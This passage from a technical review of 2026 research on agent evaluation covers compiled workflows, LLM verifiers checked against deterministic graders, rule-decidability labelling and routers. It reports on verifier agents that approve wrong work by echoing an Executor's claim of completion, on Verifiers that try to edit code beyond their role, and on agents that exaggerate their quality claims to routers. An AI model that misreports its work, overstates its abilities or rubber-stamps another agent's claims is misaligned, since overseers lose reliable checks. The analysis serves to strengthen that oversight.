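Wang, Zheng and Wei also ran stress tests that isolate the number of consecutive branch points in a workflow and the number of tool interactions a single step needs. As the number of branch points rose from 2 to 10, the share of runs that followed the workflow fell from 80% to 25%. As the number of interactions in one step rose from 3 to 27, that share fell from 100% to 66.7%, though not steadily.

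The branching result is close to what simple compounding would predict. An agent that gets each branch right about 89% of the time will get two in a row right 80% of the time, and ten in a row about 33% of the time. With 20 cases at each level, the measured 25% is only five successes, so it is not strong evidence that later branches are harder than early ones.

These tests used an ordinary agent without COVENANT. The results show why letting a controller handle the branches might help, but finding out whether it does would require running the same cases with compiled graphs.

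#### Recoveries and regressions

The main experiment compared agents with and without COVENANT. It used 120 benchmark cases, five agent designs and five models, which makes 3,000 pairs of runs.

| | Passed with COVENANT | Failed with COVENANT |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed without it** | 1,112 | 184 |
| **Failed without it** | 1,081 | 623 |

COVENANT recovered 1,081 failing runs and broke 184 that had passed. The net gain is 897 runs, or 29.9 percentage points, which takes the success rate from 43.2% to 73.1%. All 25 combinations of agent and model improved. (The same 120 cases recur in every combination, so this is much less evidence than 3,000 independent pairs would be.)

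COVENANT broke about one in seven of the runs that used to pass. The net figure doesn't show this, because it would be the same if COVENANT had recovered 897 runs and broken none. A company that already had a working agent would want to know which runs broke.

Many were in the airline scenario, where COVENANT recovered 57 runs and broke 73. Five tasks accounted for 62 of those 73, and one of them regressed in 24 of the 25 combinations. That task requires the agent to cancel every reservation that meets a condition, but with COVENANT the agent often cancelled one and stopped. According to the paper, this happened because the compiled workflow doesn't represent the repetition. That fits the published grammar for the tree, which has sequences, steps and branches but no loops. If so, the controller correctly enforced a workflow that left out the requirement to repeat the cancellation for each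 matching reservation.

The failure labels in the airline scenario point the same way. The share of runs that failed by taking a wrong path fell from 5.75% to 3.25%, while the share that failed by carrying out a step wrongly rose from 28.75% to 36.75%. (A language model assigned these labels.)

The paired runs also can't show how much of the gain came from the compiler, because COVENANT's connections to the benchmarks include custom code for tidying arguments and repairing proposals. In a smaller comparison on 85 cases, Claude Code, a coding agent, passed 34 alone, 60 with the graph and controller, and 63 when checks on each step were added. This suggests that most of the gain came from the graph and controller, although the comparison mixed two versions of the software, and the checks slightly lowered the score on the full 120 cases.

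*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects more cleanly. It tests six models on 125 customer-service tasks for a bank under three conditions: the official procedure as text, a compiled version as text, and a runtime that shows only the current part of the compiled version. The compiler starts from machine-readable constraints, so the study doesn't test translation from English.

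With GPT-4o-mini, compiling raised the pass rate from 60.8% to 75.2%, and the runtime then lowered it to 48.8%. Comparing only the first and last figures would hide the gain from compiling and suggest that the whole approach fails for this model. Two other models' pass rates stayed at exactly 85.6% and 81.6% after compiling, although one model gained nine tasks and lost nine, and the other gained and lost fourteen.

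### TraceCompiler: from past runs to a workflow

*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) builds workflows from logs of an agent's earlier runs rather than from written instructions. It is hard to tell from a log which steps were necessary. If an agent looked up a contact and then sent a payment, the payment may have needed the lookup or merely come after it. TraceCompiler treats a call as dependent on an earlier one only if it uses a value that could not have come from anywhere else.

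The compiler reduced 34 calls, taken from three past runs that requested money on Venmo, to 11. El Yadouni and Li then tested each run using only the branches that the other two had taken, and the workflow passed 15 of 21 checks on the final state. All six failures came from one run. Its recipient was missing from the Venmo friend list, and neither of the other runs had searched the phone's contacts, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money. Stopping was probably right, but the checks counted it as failure. The score doesn't measure the compiler alone, because the researchers transcribed the workflow into code by hand and wrote the rules for reading each request.

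In another set of runs, the agent had changed a Spotify playlist, but the logs didn't record whether it had added or removed songs. El Yadouni and Li classify the change as irreversible, and TraceCompiler refused to produce a workflow.

They don't report how often it would refuse across the 56 recurring scenarios in their data, which they say is the figure a prospective user needs. They also didn't measure the router that decides whether a new request matches a compiled workflow, which would need its own test suite. A wrong match could run the wrong procedure, such as the Venmo workflow, which ends by requesting money.

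### Tests for a compiler suite

A suite for compilers has to test faithful translation, rejection of ambiguous input and correct execution, and each needs its own cases.

Comparing a translation word for word with one reference is too strict. NGAC-IR's outputs were faithful in 95.7% of cases but exactly matched the reference rules in only 44.5%, because the same policy can often be written correctly in several ways. It is better to test whether the compiled rule and the reference are logically equivalent, as CaMeLoT's enforcement test did, or at least whether they give the same decisions on a range of cases. Both tests still require a correct reference.

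The suite should also test for missing rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, meaning that the policy's text justifies every rule, from coverage, meaning that every requirement in the text has a rule. A compiler that produced one correct rule from a policy with ten requirements would be faithful but would miss the other nine.

When no reference exists, a tester can have a model translate each compiled rule back into English and compare the translation with the source. NGAC-IR's version of this check, combined with a few fixed rules, flagged 10.5% of sentences for human review and found 26 of the 31 real errors. Three of the five it missed were rules that had lost a condition.

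To test how a compiler handles ambiguous input, a suite needs cases in which the right answer is to ask or refuse. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) has 419 programming tasks, each made by deleting a small piece of information from a complete task, so that the question that would recover it could be recorded. A tester could do the same to the shop's refund policy by deleting the $100 limit. The compiler should then ask about the limit and produce a rule once it has the answer. The suite would also need the unedited policy, which the compiler should accept without a question.

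Without such labels, a suite can mark a compiler wrong for correctly detecting an ambiguity. The benchmark data in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas. Declining to translate them is reasonable, but a plain accuracy score would count it as an error.

That paper adds a filter that accepts or withholds each translation, partly by translating the instruction five times and checking whether the results agree. Agreement helps, but in one of the logics tested, 37.5% of the translations that agreed were still wrong. The filter's guarantee limits wrong acceptances as a share of all instructions. With the limit set at 10%, the filter accepted 34.7% of instructions in the same logic, so nearly three in ten of the accepted translations could be wrong without exceeding the limit. A suite should therefore report both the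 error rate among accepted translations and the share of instructions accepted.

To test execution, the tester should start from rules or workflows that a person has already checked, so that a translation error can't be mistaken for a runtime error. The cases should include a plan that obeys each rule and one that breaks it, and should cover both outcomes of every condition. They should also test repetition. For example, if the policy says to cancel every qualifying reservation, at least one test customer should have three qualifying reservations.

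## Verifier agents checked against a deterministic grader

An agent can carry out a correct workflow badly, so many pipelines end with a verifier. When the verifier is a language model, a tester can compare its verdicts with those of a deterministic grader, a program that inspects the finished work and always gives the same result for the same files. The grader serves as the answer key, which the verifier never sees.

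### Four outcomes and two error rates

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct** | Correct accept | False reject |
| **Work is wrong** | False accept | Correct reject |

The false-accept rate is the share of wrong work that the verifier accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so adding correct cases to a suite doesn't by itself change the false-accept rate.

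It does change accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. If 95 of 100 refunds in a suite are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the five bad ones. Many studies instead report F1, which combines the share of problems a verifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. But *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) warns that verifiers with similar F1 scores can err in opposite directions, and suggests reporting both kinds of error alongside F1. After a false accept, the shop tells a customer that a missing refund has gone through, while a false reject sends a good refund to staff for review.

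### A verifier that rejects everything

Spivey and Huang (2026), in *BeTaL-GBI*, study a gate that checks proposed changes to health records before software makes them. In their first experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, produced 768 outputs. The gate couldn't parse 369 of them, and the other 399 broke the required format, so it rejected all 768. It let no dangerous proposal through, but a gate that rejected every input by default would have had the same result. Spivey and Huang point out that its 100% detection rate came with a 100% false-reject rate.

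Their next version added clean controls. They generated 512 synthetic tasks, planted severe contradictions in 116, such as expired records or missing evidence, and deliberately left 99 clean. The gate refused all 116 contradictions and none of the 99 clean records. (A broader definition of "clean" gives 5 wrong refusals out of 117, or 4.3%, which just misses their 4% target. They report both.)

These results come from a strictness setting of 0.6. At 0.7, the gate became too strict and refused 18 of the 99 clean records. The second experiment ran no language model, though, and Spivey and Huang chose the contradictions themselves. The perfect score therefore shows that the gate's rules work as designed, but not how the gate would handle an unfamiliar error.

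### TeamBench: a verdict and a grade for the same files

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as verifiers, each in a team with a Planner and an Executor. The Planner reads the full requirements and sends instructions. The Executor, which sees only those instructions and a short brief, edits files and runs commands. The Verifier reads the full requirements, the finished files and the Executor's logs, then decides whether the work passes. Most of the tasks involve software, such as fixing the security holes in a login module.

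Many agent systems assign such roles only in the prompt. TeamBench gives each role its own container, an isolated environment with only the files and tools the role may use, so the Verifier can't edit the code or run tests. In a comparison on 25 tasks, Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only the prompt assigned the roles, and 72 times with separate containers. The teams' pass rates were nearly the same, at 42.7% and 40.5%, so they didn't show that some Verifiers were doing the Executor's job.

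The Verifier records its verdict in a file that no other role can write. Its instructions are to pass the work only if it meets every requirement. A grading script then checks the same files in another container, using expected answers that the agents can't read. The work counts as correct only if it passes every check.

Kim and colleagues used three compact models in their main experiment on verdicts: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. They tried all 27 ways of assigning the models to the three roles on 25 tasks with three variants each, a total of 2,025 runs. Of these, 1,083 produced both a verdict and a grade.

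| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 285 | 20 | 305 |
| **Wrong** | 384 | 394 | 778 |

The verifiers accepted 384 of 778 incorrect results, a false-accept rate of 49.4% (95% interval 45.9 to 52.9), and rejected 20 of 305 correct ones, a false-reject rate of 6.6%. Their overall accuracy was 62.7%. A verifier that rejected everything would have been 71.8% accurate on the same runs, because only 28% of the results were correct.

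The models differed a lot. Each one was the Verifier in 675 runs.

| Verifier | Verdicts recorded | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 553 | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 331 | 60.1% | 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 199 | 77.0% | 18.6% |

Gemini-3 Flash accepted 77% of the wrong work and 81% of the correct work, so its acceptance was almost no evidence that the work was correct. The pooled rate of 49.4% depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Mini, which supplied about half the verdicts. Giving the three models equal weight would raise the rate to 58%. The interval around the pooled rate is probably also too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent even though they repeat the same 25 tasks.

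When Kim and colleagues examined the false accepts, they found that Haiku often approved work without inspecting the evidence, and Gemini often repeated the Executor's claim to have finished. People may not do much better. In a small pilot, all 11 human teams signed off on their work, and the grader passed none of it. (Zero is a lower bound, because the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the test environment when they regraded the work.)

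Some of the false accepts may be correct solutions that the grader wrongly rejected. Kim and colleagues audited 90 tasks and, for 58 of them, found evidence that the grader would accept a correct solution. On the tasks that passed the full audit, the false-accept rate was 38.7%, compared with the headline figure of 49.4%. They present this as the same pattern, which seems fair, but the gap is too large to treat the headline figure as precise.

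Three language models also judged 285 runs, but their judgments did not help validate the grader. Agreement among the models was 0.74 when they could see the grader's verdict and 0.07 when they couldn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### The 942 runs without a verdict

The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of software errors, timeouts or Verifiers that never finished. If a pipeline blocks any work that has no verdict, these runs count as rejections. Kim and colleagues calculate that the false-accept rate then falls to 22.3%, or 384 of 1,720 runs (778 + 942).

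That calculation assumes that all 942 submissions were wrong. If 28% of them were correct, as in the other runs, the false-accept rate would be about 26%, and the false-reject rate would rise from 6.6% to about 50%. The true share of correct submissions may well be lower than 28%, since a run that crashes is less likely to have produced correct work. But blocking unverified work reduces false accepts partly by increasing false rejects, and the 22.3% figure leaves out that increase.

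Kim and colleagues also calculate an overall failure rate of 66.5%, counting every false accept, false reject and missing verdict as a Verifier failure. This rate measures reliability rather than judgement, and it includes some crashes the Verifier didn't cause.

Missing verdicts can distort comparisons between systems too. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed other TeamBench runs, in which full teams passed 35.4% of the time and fully informed single agents 15.9%. Single agents often omitted the sign-off file. When the analysis stopped counting a missing file alone as a failure, the pass rates became 36.0% for teams and 31.1% for single agents, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

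### What an acceptance is worth

A person relying on a verifier wants to know how likely accepted work is to be correct. That depends on the verifier's error rates and on how much of the work was correct in the first place. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(correct | accepted) = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

Here p is the share of submitted work that is correct, r is the false-reject rate and a is the false-accept rate.

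Suppose agents submit 1,000 pieces of work and half are correct. At TeamBench's pooled rates, the verifier accepts 467 of the 500 correct pieces and 247 of the 500 wrong ones. Of the 714 pieces it accepts, 467 are correct, or about 65%, compared with 50% of all submissions.

If only 300 of the 1,000 pieces of work are correct, the verifier accepts 280 of those and 346 of the wrong ones, so about 45% of the work it accepts is correct.

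Rejections are more informative. In the first example, the verifier rejects 286 pieces, of which 33 are correct, so a rejection lowers the chance that a piece is correct from 50% to about 12%.

How much a verifier's acceptance raises the chance that an output is correct also depends on the model. If that chance starts at 50%, acceptance by GPT-5.4 Mini raises it to 73%, and acceptance by Gemini-3 Flash raises it to 51%. A verifier with the pooled false-reject rate would need a false-accept rate below 5% to raise it to 95%.

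These examples assume the error rates stay the same as the share of correct work changes. The rates might change too, because a better Executor may make mistakes that are harder to catch.

### Better evidence and newer models

The three Verifiers in TeamBench's verdict table are small models from before May 2026, so the table doesn't show how a current frontier model would do as a verifier. TeamBench's May 2026 leaderboard includes models up to Claude Opus 4.7, but it scores whole teams and single agents and doesn't give false-accept rates.

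*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a different suite, which has 637 pairs of personal-assistant runs. One run in each pair contains a planted failure, and the other is a clean control. Every verifier used the same model, but they differed in what evidence they received and how they used it.

| Verifier | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
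|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's final response | 51% | 68% |
| Same verifier, with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |

Sanayei and colleagues built Sauron, which searches both the log and the final state of the environment, and checks each claim against its source before using it. At those error rates, an acceptance would raise the probability that the work is correct from 50% to 97%. Planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones, but on 2,586 criteria that people had labelled in ordinary runs, Sauron caught 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of the criteria it flagged were unmet.

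The first two rows are good evidence that a capable model can be a useless verifier if it sees only the agent's own account of its work. This may also explain some of TeamBench's results, since its Verifiers couldn't run any tests and had to rely on the Executor's logs.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a similarly restricted verifier in simulated retail customer service, a setting closer to the refund example. Each of the six models, including Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V4 Pro, checked its own work by reading up to eight recent messages, without access to the shop's database. The verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). In a smaller airline test, it again rejected 61% of wrong results, but also 7 of 17 correct ones. It ran only after the agent had finished, so rejecting a mistaken refund did not reverse it.

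Some verifiers are too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) finds that most model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers, but cites one for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Verifiers that models write as programs also tend to be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), those written by GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of 1,566 valid solutions.

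### Which rules can code check?

Code can check some rules without a model, such as a $100 limit on refunds, but others take judgement, such as a requirement that an apology to a customer be adequate. The rules have to be sorted into these two kinds, and in *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether language models can do it.

Rhodes split each rule into conditions and asked models to label each one "decidable" or "judgment". A condition is decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. Otherwise it needs judgment. For example, a rule might require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material.

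Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B labelled 832 conditions from six sources. They agreed almost perfectly on deliberately clear cases, but often disagreed on 231 conditions drawn from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which oversees US brokers. The table shows their errors on that regulatory text, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Conditions sent to code | Of those, needed judgement | Checkable conditions sent to a judge |
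|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 152 | 17 (11%) | 18 of 153 (12%) |
| Claude Opus | 75 | 5 (7%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 1 (2%) | 113 of 153 (74%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 145 | 29 (20%) | 37 of 153 (24%) |

The third column gives the false-decidable rate as a percentage. Sonnet's was about one in nine. Rhodes's cost model uses roughly that rate as the worst case for a permissive model, but Llama's was higher, at one in five. The last column shows the opposite error, sending a judge a condition that code could have checked. GPT-4o almost never sent a judgement call to code, but it did so by sending most of the checkable conditions to a judge.

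GPT-4o was less cautious on another set of rules, 73 conditions from a working credit agent. It labelled 71% of the judgement calls as decidable, the highest share of the four. Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they mention data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". But if the agent fills in that field itself, code that reads it only confirms what the agent has claimed. The set includes only 24 judgement calls, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

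The answer key for the regulatory text is also weak, because a language model assigned the labels. Rhodes repeated the test on 53 FINRA rules that a person had labeled. The models again disagreed about which rules code could check, but all four tended to escalate too much. The evidence that the models disagree is therefore stronger than the evidence that they err in opposite directions.

#### The cost of each error

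Rhodes's cost model compares the two errors. Suppose an agent needs N checks, code handles a share q of them, and a judge handles the rest at a cost of c per call. If f is the false-decidable rate and L is the expected loss when code wrongly settles a judgement call, then:

total cost = N(1 − q)c + NqfL

The cost of running code is small enough to ignore. If a firm runs 10,000 checks like those in the regulatory text and each judge call costs one cent, sorting the conditions with Sonnet results in about 3,420 judge calls and about 736 conditions that code settles wrongly. Sorting them with GPT-4o results in about 8,225 calls and about 43 wrongly settled conditions. Using GPT-4o therefore adds about $48 in judge calls and avoids about 693 errors, which is worthwhile if an error costs the firm more than about seven cents on average. That seems very likely in a regulated business.

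However, the model doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. If the judge is a language model like TeamBench's Verifiers, its verdict on an escalated condition may be wrong, and GPT-4o's caution helps less than the formula implies.

#### Attempts to sort the rules better

More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often. But on 71 conditions where they newly agreed, they were right only 57.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for always answering "decidable".

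Another approach is to use code only when all four models label a condition decidable. On regulatory text, 97.0% of the conditions selected this way were checkable, but the approach found only about a fifth of all checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistake, 7 of the 41 selected conditions needed judgement.

Rhodes then tested the code itself, requiring each check to read fields that the agent can't write and to give the same answer when the record is reworded. This cut the number of wrongly selected conditions from 7 to 3, but also the total selected from 41 to 20. The share of selected conditions that were truly checkable rose only from 83% to 85%, and Rhodes acknowledges that the method missed its target.

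GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, and the study tests no current frontier model. Rhodes later added only one model, the small open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which labelled 92% of the judgement calls in the credit agent's rules as decidable.

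## Routers compared with every available choice

A company that already runs a router has a log of thousands of its decisions, but it can't score those decisions from the log, because the log shows only how each request turned out on the route the router chose.

Comparing routes within the log doesn't help much either. Suppose the shop's router sends simple requests to a cheap model, which completes 95% of them, and hard requests to an expensive model, which completes 70%. The cheap model looks better in the log, but it received only the simple requests. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) names the difficulty of the request, the type of user and the old routing policy as factors that distort such comparisons. Statistical methods can estimate the missing outcomes, and *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) uses them to train a router from logs. These estimates generally depend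 on the log containing whatever influenced the old router's choices.

A table of the outcome of every request on every route, here called an outcome table, avoids the problem and can be used to score even a router trained on logs.

### A table of four requests

In this invented table for the shop, a completed request is worth 1 and a failed one 0. Calling either specialist agent subtracts 0.1 from the score, and calling the general model subtracts 0.3. A refund that the payments agent completes therefore scores 0.9.

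| Request | Payments agent | Shipping agent | General model | Best available | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a broken kettle | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 (payments) |
| Find a late parcel | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 (shipping) |
| Resend a lost parcel | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 (payments) |
| Compare two kettles | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 (general) |
| **Average** | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

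The best fixed choice is the single route with the highest average, here the general model at 0.70. Choosing the best route for each request would average 0.85. Headroom is the difference between these two averages, 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. Route regret is the router's average shortfall from the best choice for each request. The router averages 0.60, so its regret is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25.

The three quantities fit together:

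route regret = headroom − (router's average − best fixed choice's average)

Here that is 0.15 − (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.25. The router made the best choice on three of the four requests, but the shop would do better to remove it and send every request to the general model.

Headroom also depends on prices. If calls were free, the general model would score 1 on every request and no router could improve on it.

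### Headroom that no router can reach

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a table of 391,645 results from 33 models on 21 datasets. Building it took about 1,000 hours of GPU time and $2,772 in fees. Several recent routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, didn't reliably beat the best single model. They did worst on questions that few models answered correctly, where routing matters most. When at most three of the 20 smaller models answered a question correctly, two of the leading routers picked a correct model less than 25% of the time.

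Li and colleagues interpret the large remaining gap as the amount by which routers could improve. Better routers could probably close some of it, but there are two reasons to expect a smaller improvement.

Luck can inflate estimates of how well the best possible router would do. Suppose ten models each have an independent 10% chance of answering a question correctly. A router that must pick one model will succeed 10% of the time, whichever one it picks. But a table with one recorded answer per model will contain at least one correct answer 65% of the time, and the usual way of computing the best choice counts that as a success. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, uses this example to distinguish the best a router could do from the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

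Recording only one answer per model inflates the best-choice score less when the models are strong, but a router also has less to gain. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026), three models each answered 500 competition maths problems 30 times. Always using the best model gave 96.1% accuracy, and picking the model with the highest success rate on each problem gave 97.4%, so a perfect router could gain 1.3 points. With only one recorded answer per model, the best-choice score would have been between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answer was kept. Asking the smallest model three times was about as likely to produce at least one correct answer as asking all three models once, so much of the apparent benefit of choosing between models comes from trying again.

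An option can succeed by luck, and the obvious remedy is to repeat runs. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) limits this to two runs per option and counts an option only if both are correct. This removes most lucky successes, though it also penalises good but inconsistent options.

The other reason is that a router has to choose before seeing any answers. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) measured headroom of 9.7 to 30.7 points for eight small models on four benchmarks. The best router that saw only the prompt captured 7.5% to 14.4% of that headroom. The researchers describe the full headroom as certified, but their intervals guarantee only 1.6 to 18.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

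Lucky guesses may account for some of this headroom too. Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice, usually with four options. If eight models guessed independently on a four-option question, at least one would be right about 90% of the time. These models did much better than guessing, but when they don't know the answer, a router is unlikely to be able to predict from the prompt which one will guess correctly.

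### COVER: choosing a team of agents

When a router chooses a team of agents, its effect is harder to isolate because a different team sends different messages to the finalizer, the component that writes the final answer. In *COVER* (Sugumar and Gopinath, 2026), the router sees a question and a public description of each worker, and each worker privately holds some of the evidence.

Suppose one system picks a team and answers wrongly, while another uses a different team and finalizer and answers correctly. The second team may have been better, or the second finalizer may have made better use of evidence that was no better. Sugumar and Gopinath prove that no number of reruns of the two systems can distinguish these explanations. They therefore hold everything after the router fixed, including the workers, the order of their messages and the finalizer. They also fix the list of permitted teams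 and what the router may see, and finish the routers before comparing them on the test questions.

Their simplest table isolates selection, because no language model writes an answer. Each of 300 questions comes with four workers, and the router picks three. A program checks whether the team holds all the required evidence. Exactly one of the four possible teams does, so route regret is the share of questions on which the router picks the wrong team. Route regret was 11.0% for the researchers' router and 31.3% for a simpler classifier, and it would be 75% for random picks.

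#### Better evidence, nearly the same answers

Sugumar and Gopinath next had Llama models answer 300 questions, running only the teams that the two routers had picked. Those results are enough to compare the two routers but not to measure their regret. In the shop's table, comparing the router with the general model requires 7 of the 12 results.

| | Complete evidence delivered | Correct final answers |
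|---|---|---|
| Researchers' router | 81.67% | 36.33% |
| Simpler classifier | 62.67% | 35.33% |
| Difference | 19 points | 1 point |

The 95% interval for the difference in correct answers runs from −0.67 to 2.67 points, so the test doesn't show that better routing produced better answers.

A weak finalizer could explain this. Let f be the chance of a correct answer when the evidence is complete, and g the chance when it isn't. If these chances are the same for both routers, then:

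gain in correct answers = gain in complete evidence × (f − g)

If a finalizer were right 90% of the time with complete evidence and 10% of the time without it, the 19-point gain in evidence would produce a 15-point gain in answers. The observed gain of 1 point implies that the finalizer was only about 5 points more accurate with complete evidence than without it. An engineer who looked only at final answers would conclude that the two routers were about equally good.

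But the researchers' follow-up doesn't support blaming the finalizer in particular. Replacing the Llama finalizer with GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, raised accuracy by 9 to 10 points but increased the better router's lead only from 1.7 to 2.3 points, a change well within the noise. With GPT-OSS as the workers, the lead was about 4 points with either finalizer, so the Llama workers' messages may have been part of the problem. A model may also remember the answers to some questions from training and not need the evidence. In a later study of 1,000 new questions with GPT-OSS, the better router led by 8.7 points.

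#### A router that lost to using everyone

The last test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools for messages, reminders and similar jobs. Sugumar and Gopinath ran 16 possible teams on each of 14 tasks and scored each team on the share of required steps it completed safely.

The best team for each task averaged 0.768. Using all five workers every time averaged 0.655, as did using the team that had done best on earlier tasks, so a router could improve on either by at most 0.113. The router averaged 0.637, lower than both. Its regret, the gap between its score and that of the best team, was 0.131. The researchers had set a target of at most 0.10 in advance, and they report the result as a failure.

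However, the score ignores the cost of running workers. The router used three workers on average instead of five, so it would come out ahead if the score deducted more than 0.009 per worker. The headroom is also uncertain because there were only 14 tasks and each team ran once per task, so the best of 16 single runs will sometimes be best by luck.

### RouteAudit: choosing which verifiers to call

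Calling a verifier costs money, so a pipeline might use a router to decide which verifiers to call for each request. *ROUTEAUDIT* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,319 held-out grade-school maths problems from GSM8K.

A small model and a larger one each answer the problem. One verifier prompts the small model to check its own answer, another does the same with the larger model, and a third compares the two answers. A separate component, the same for every router, uses the verdicts to choose which answer to give. The researchers tested four setups, pairing each of two small models with either two or three of the verifiers.

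#### Every fixed choice

With three verifiers, a pipeline can always call the same one, the same pair, all three, or none, which makes eight fixed choices. If it calls none, it gives no answer. With two verifiers there are four.

An earlier analysis by Hu and colleagues left out the option of giving no answer. At 12 of the 28 combinations of setup and price they examined, calls were so expensive that every fixed choice lost money. The analysis showed headroom for a router in those cases, although the best policy was never to call a verifier.

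Comparing routers with every fixed choice also shows whether a saving requires a router. The verifier that compares the two answers did as well alone as all the verifiers together, with about 90% of final answers correct in every setup. A router that learned to call only that verifier would cut calls by half or two-thirds compared with calling them all, but one line of configuration that always selects that verifier would save just as many.

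The extra verifiers add so little partly because they tend to make the same errors. The correlation between errors was 0.57 to 0.88 for the pairs that the researchers measured, so a second verifier often accepts the same wrong answer as the first. There was also little room for improvement, since the larger model's own answers were right 89.3% of the time and using every verifier raised that by at most about half a percentage point.

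#### 480 trainings and no gain

The researchers trained six types of router with four kinds of input in each of four setups, using five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 480 training runs. At the main price, calling every available verifier cost a tenth of what a correct answer was worth. No type of router beat the best fixed choice in any setup. The most successful type had itself learned a fixed choice, calling the same verifier every time.

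At that price, even a router that knew every outcome in advance would have gained only 0.0106 to 0.0165 (1.1 to 1.7 points), not counting the option of giving no answer. The researchers had decided that a gain below 0.01 wouldn't matter in practice, so a real router would have had to capture most of this headroom to be worth using. The best router in Shihab and colleagues' study captured about a seventh of it.

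Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure headroom before training routers, and stop if it is close to the smallest gain they care about. This seems right, and it takes little extra work, because the measurement uses the outcome table already needed to score the routers. It should use training data, so that the test problems stay unseen. Stopping would have saved very little computing here, since the routers were tiny and all 480 training runs took less than three hours combined. It would matter much more for a router that is itself a large language model.

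#### What the failure leaves open

The study classifies all four results at the main price as inconclusive, so a useful router could still exist. With so many comparisons on 1,319 problems, its test would detect a true gain of 0.01 only 2.7% of the time and a gain of 0.03 only 44% of the time. The upper limits on headroom were 0.034 to 0.045, but the study didn't verify how reliable those limits are.

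Headroom was much larger at most of the other prices the researchers tried, where calling every verifier cost as much as a correct answer was worth. The routers mostly failed to capture it. But the researchers had trained them for the main price, so this is little evidence of what routers trained for those other prices could do.

### The Provenance Paradox: choosing by agents' own claims

When agents come from different companies, a router may have no outcome table and rely on the quality claims in each agent's listing. Prakash (2026) argues in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* that relying on those claims can be worse than choosing at random.

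The evidence comes mainly from a simulation of ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven agents reported their quality nearly accurately. The other three exaggerated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. Each routing method handled 100 tasks.

| Routing method | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Highest claimed quality | 0.55 |
| Random | 0.68 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 |

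#### How much the assumptions decide

The claims-based router always picks the agent with the highest claim, and the set-up guarantees that this agent is exaggerating. Its average score is therefore the true quality of the agents with the highest claims, plus slight random variation. Routing by claims does worse than choosing at random whenever those agents are below average, as they were here. The verified scores are the agents' true quality, so a router that uses them must find the best agent. Simulating more tasks would make the averages more precise but wouldn't test any of these assumptions.

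The simulation also has no headroom above the best fixed choice. Each agent is equally good at every task, so the same agent, at 0.95, is best for every request. The simulation tests whether a buyer can find the best supplier, which is a real problem but an easier one than matching requests to agents.

Prakash varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and how much they exaggerated. Routing by claims did worse than random in 10 of 36 combinations, mostly when at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a moderate or large amount. So the paradox isn't general even within the simulation. Prakash acknowledges this, but writes in the abstract that the effect emerges "reliably" when dishonest agents are present. Exaggeration did make routing by claims worse than routing by verified quality in every combination.

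#### Ten tasks with real models

The test with real models used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. Prakash gave the restricted version the highest claimed quality, so the router always picked it. The router averaged 8.9 out of 10 over ten reasoning tasks, compared with 9.3 for random choice.

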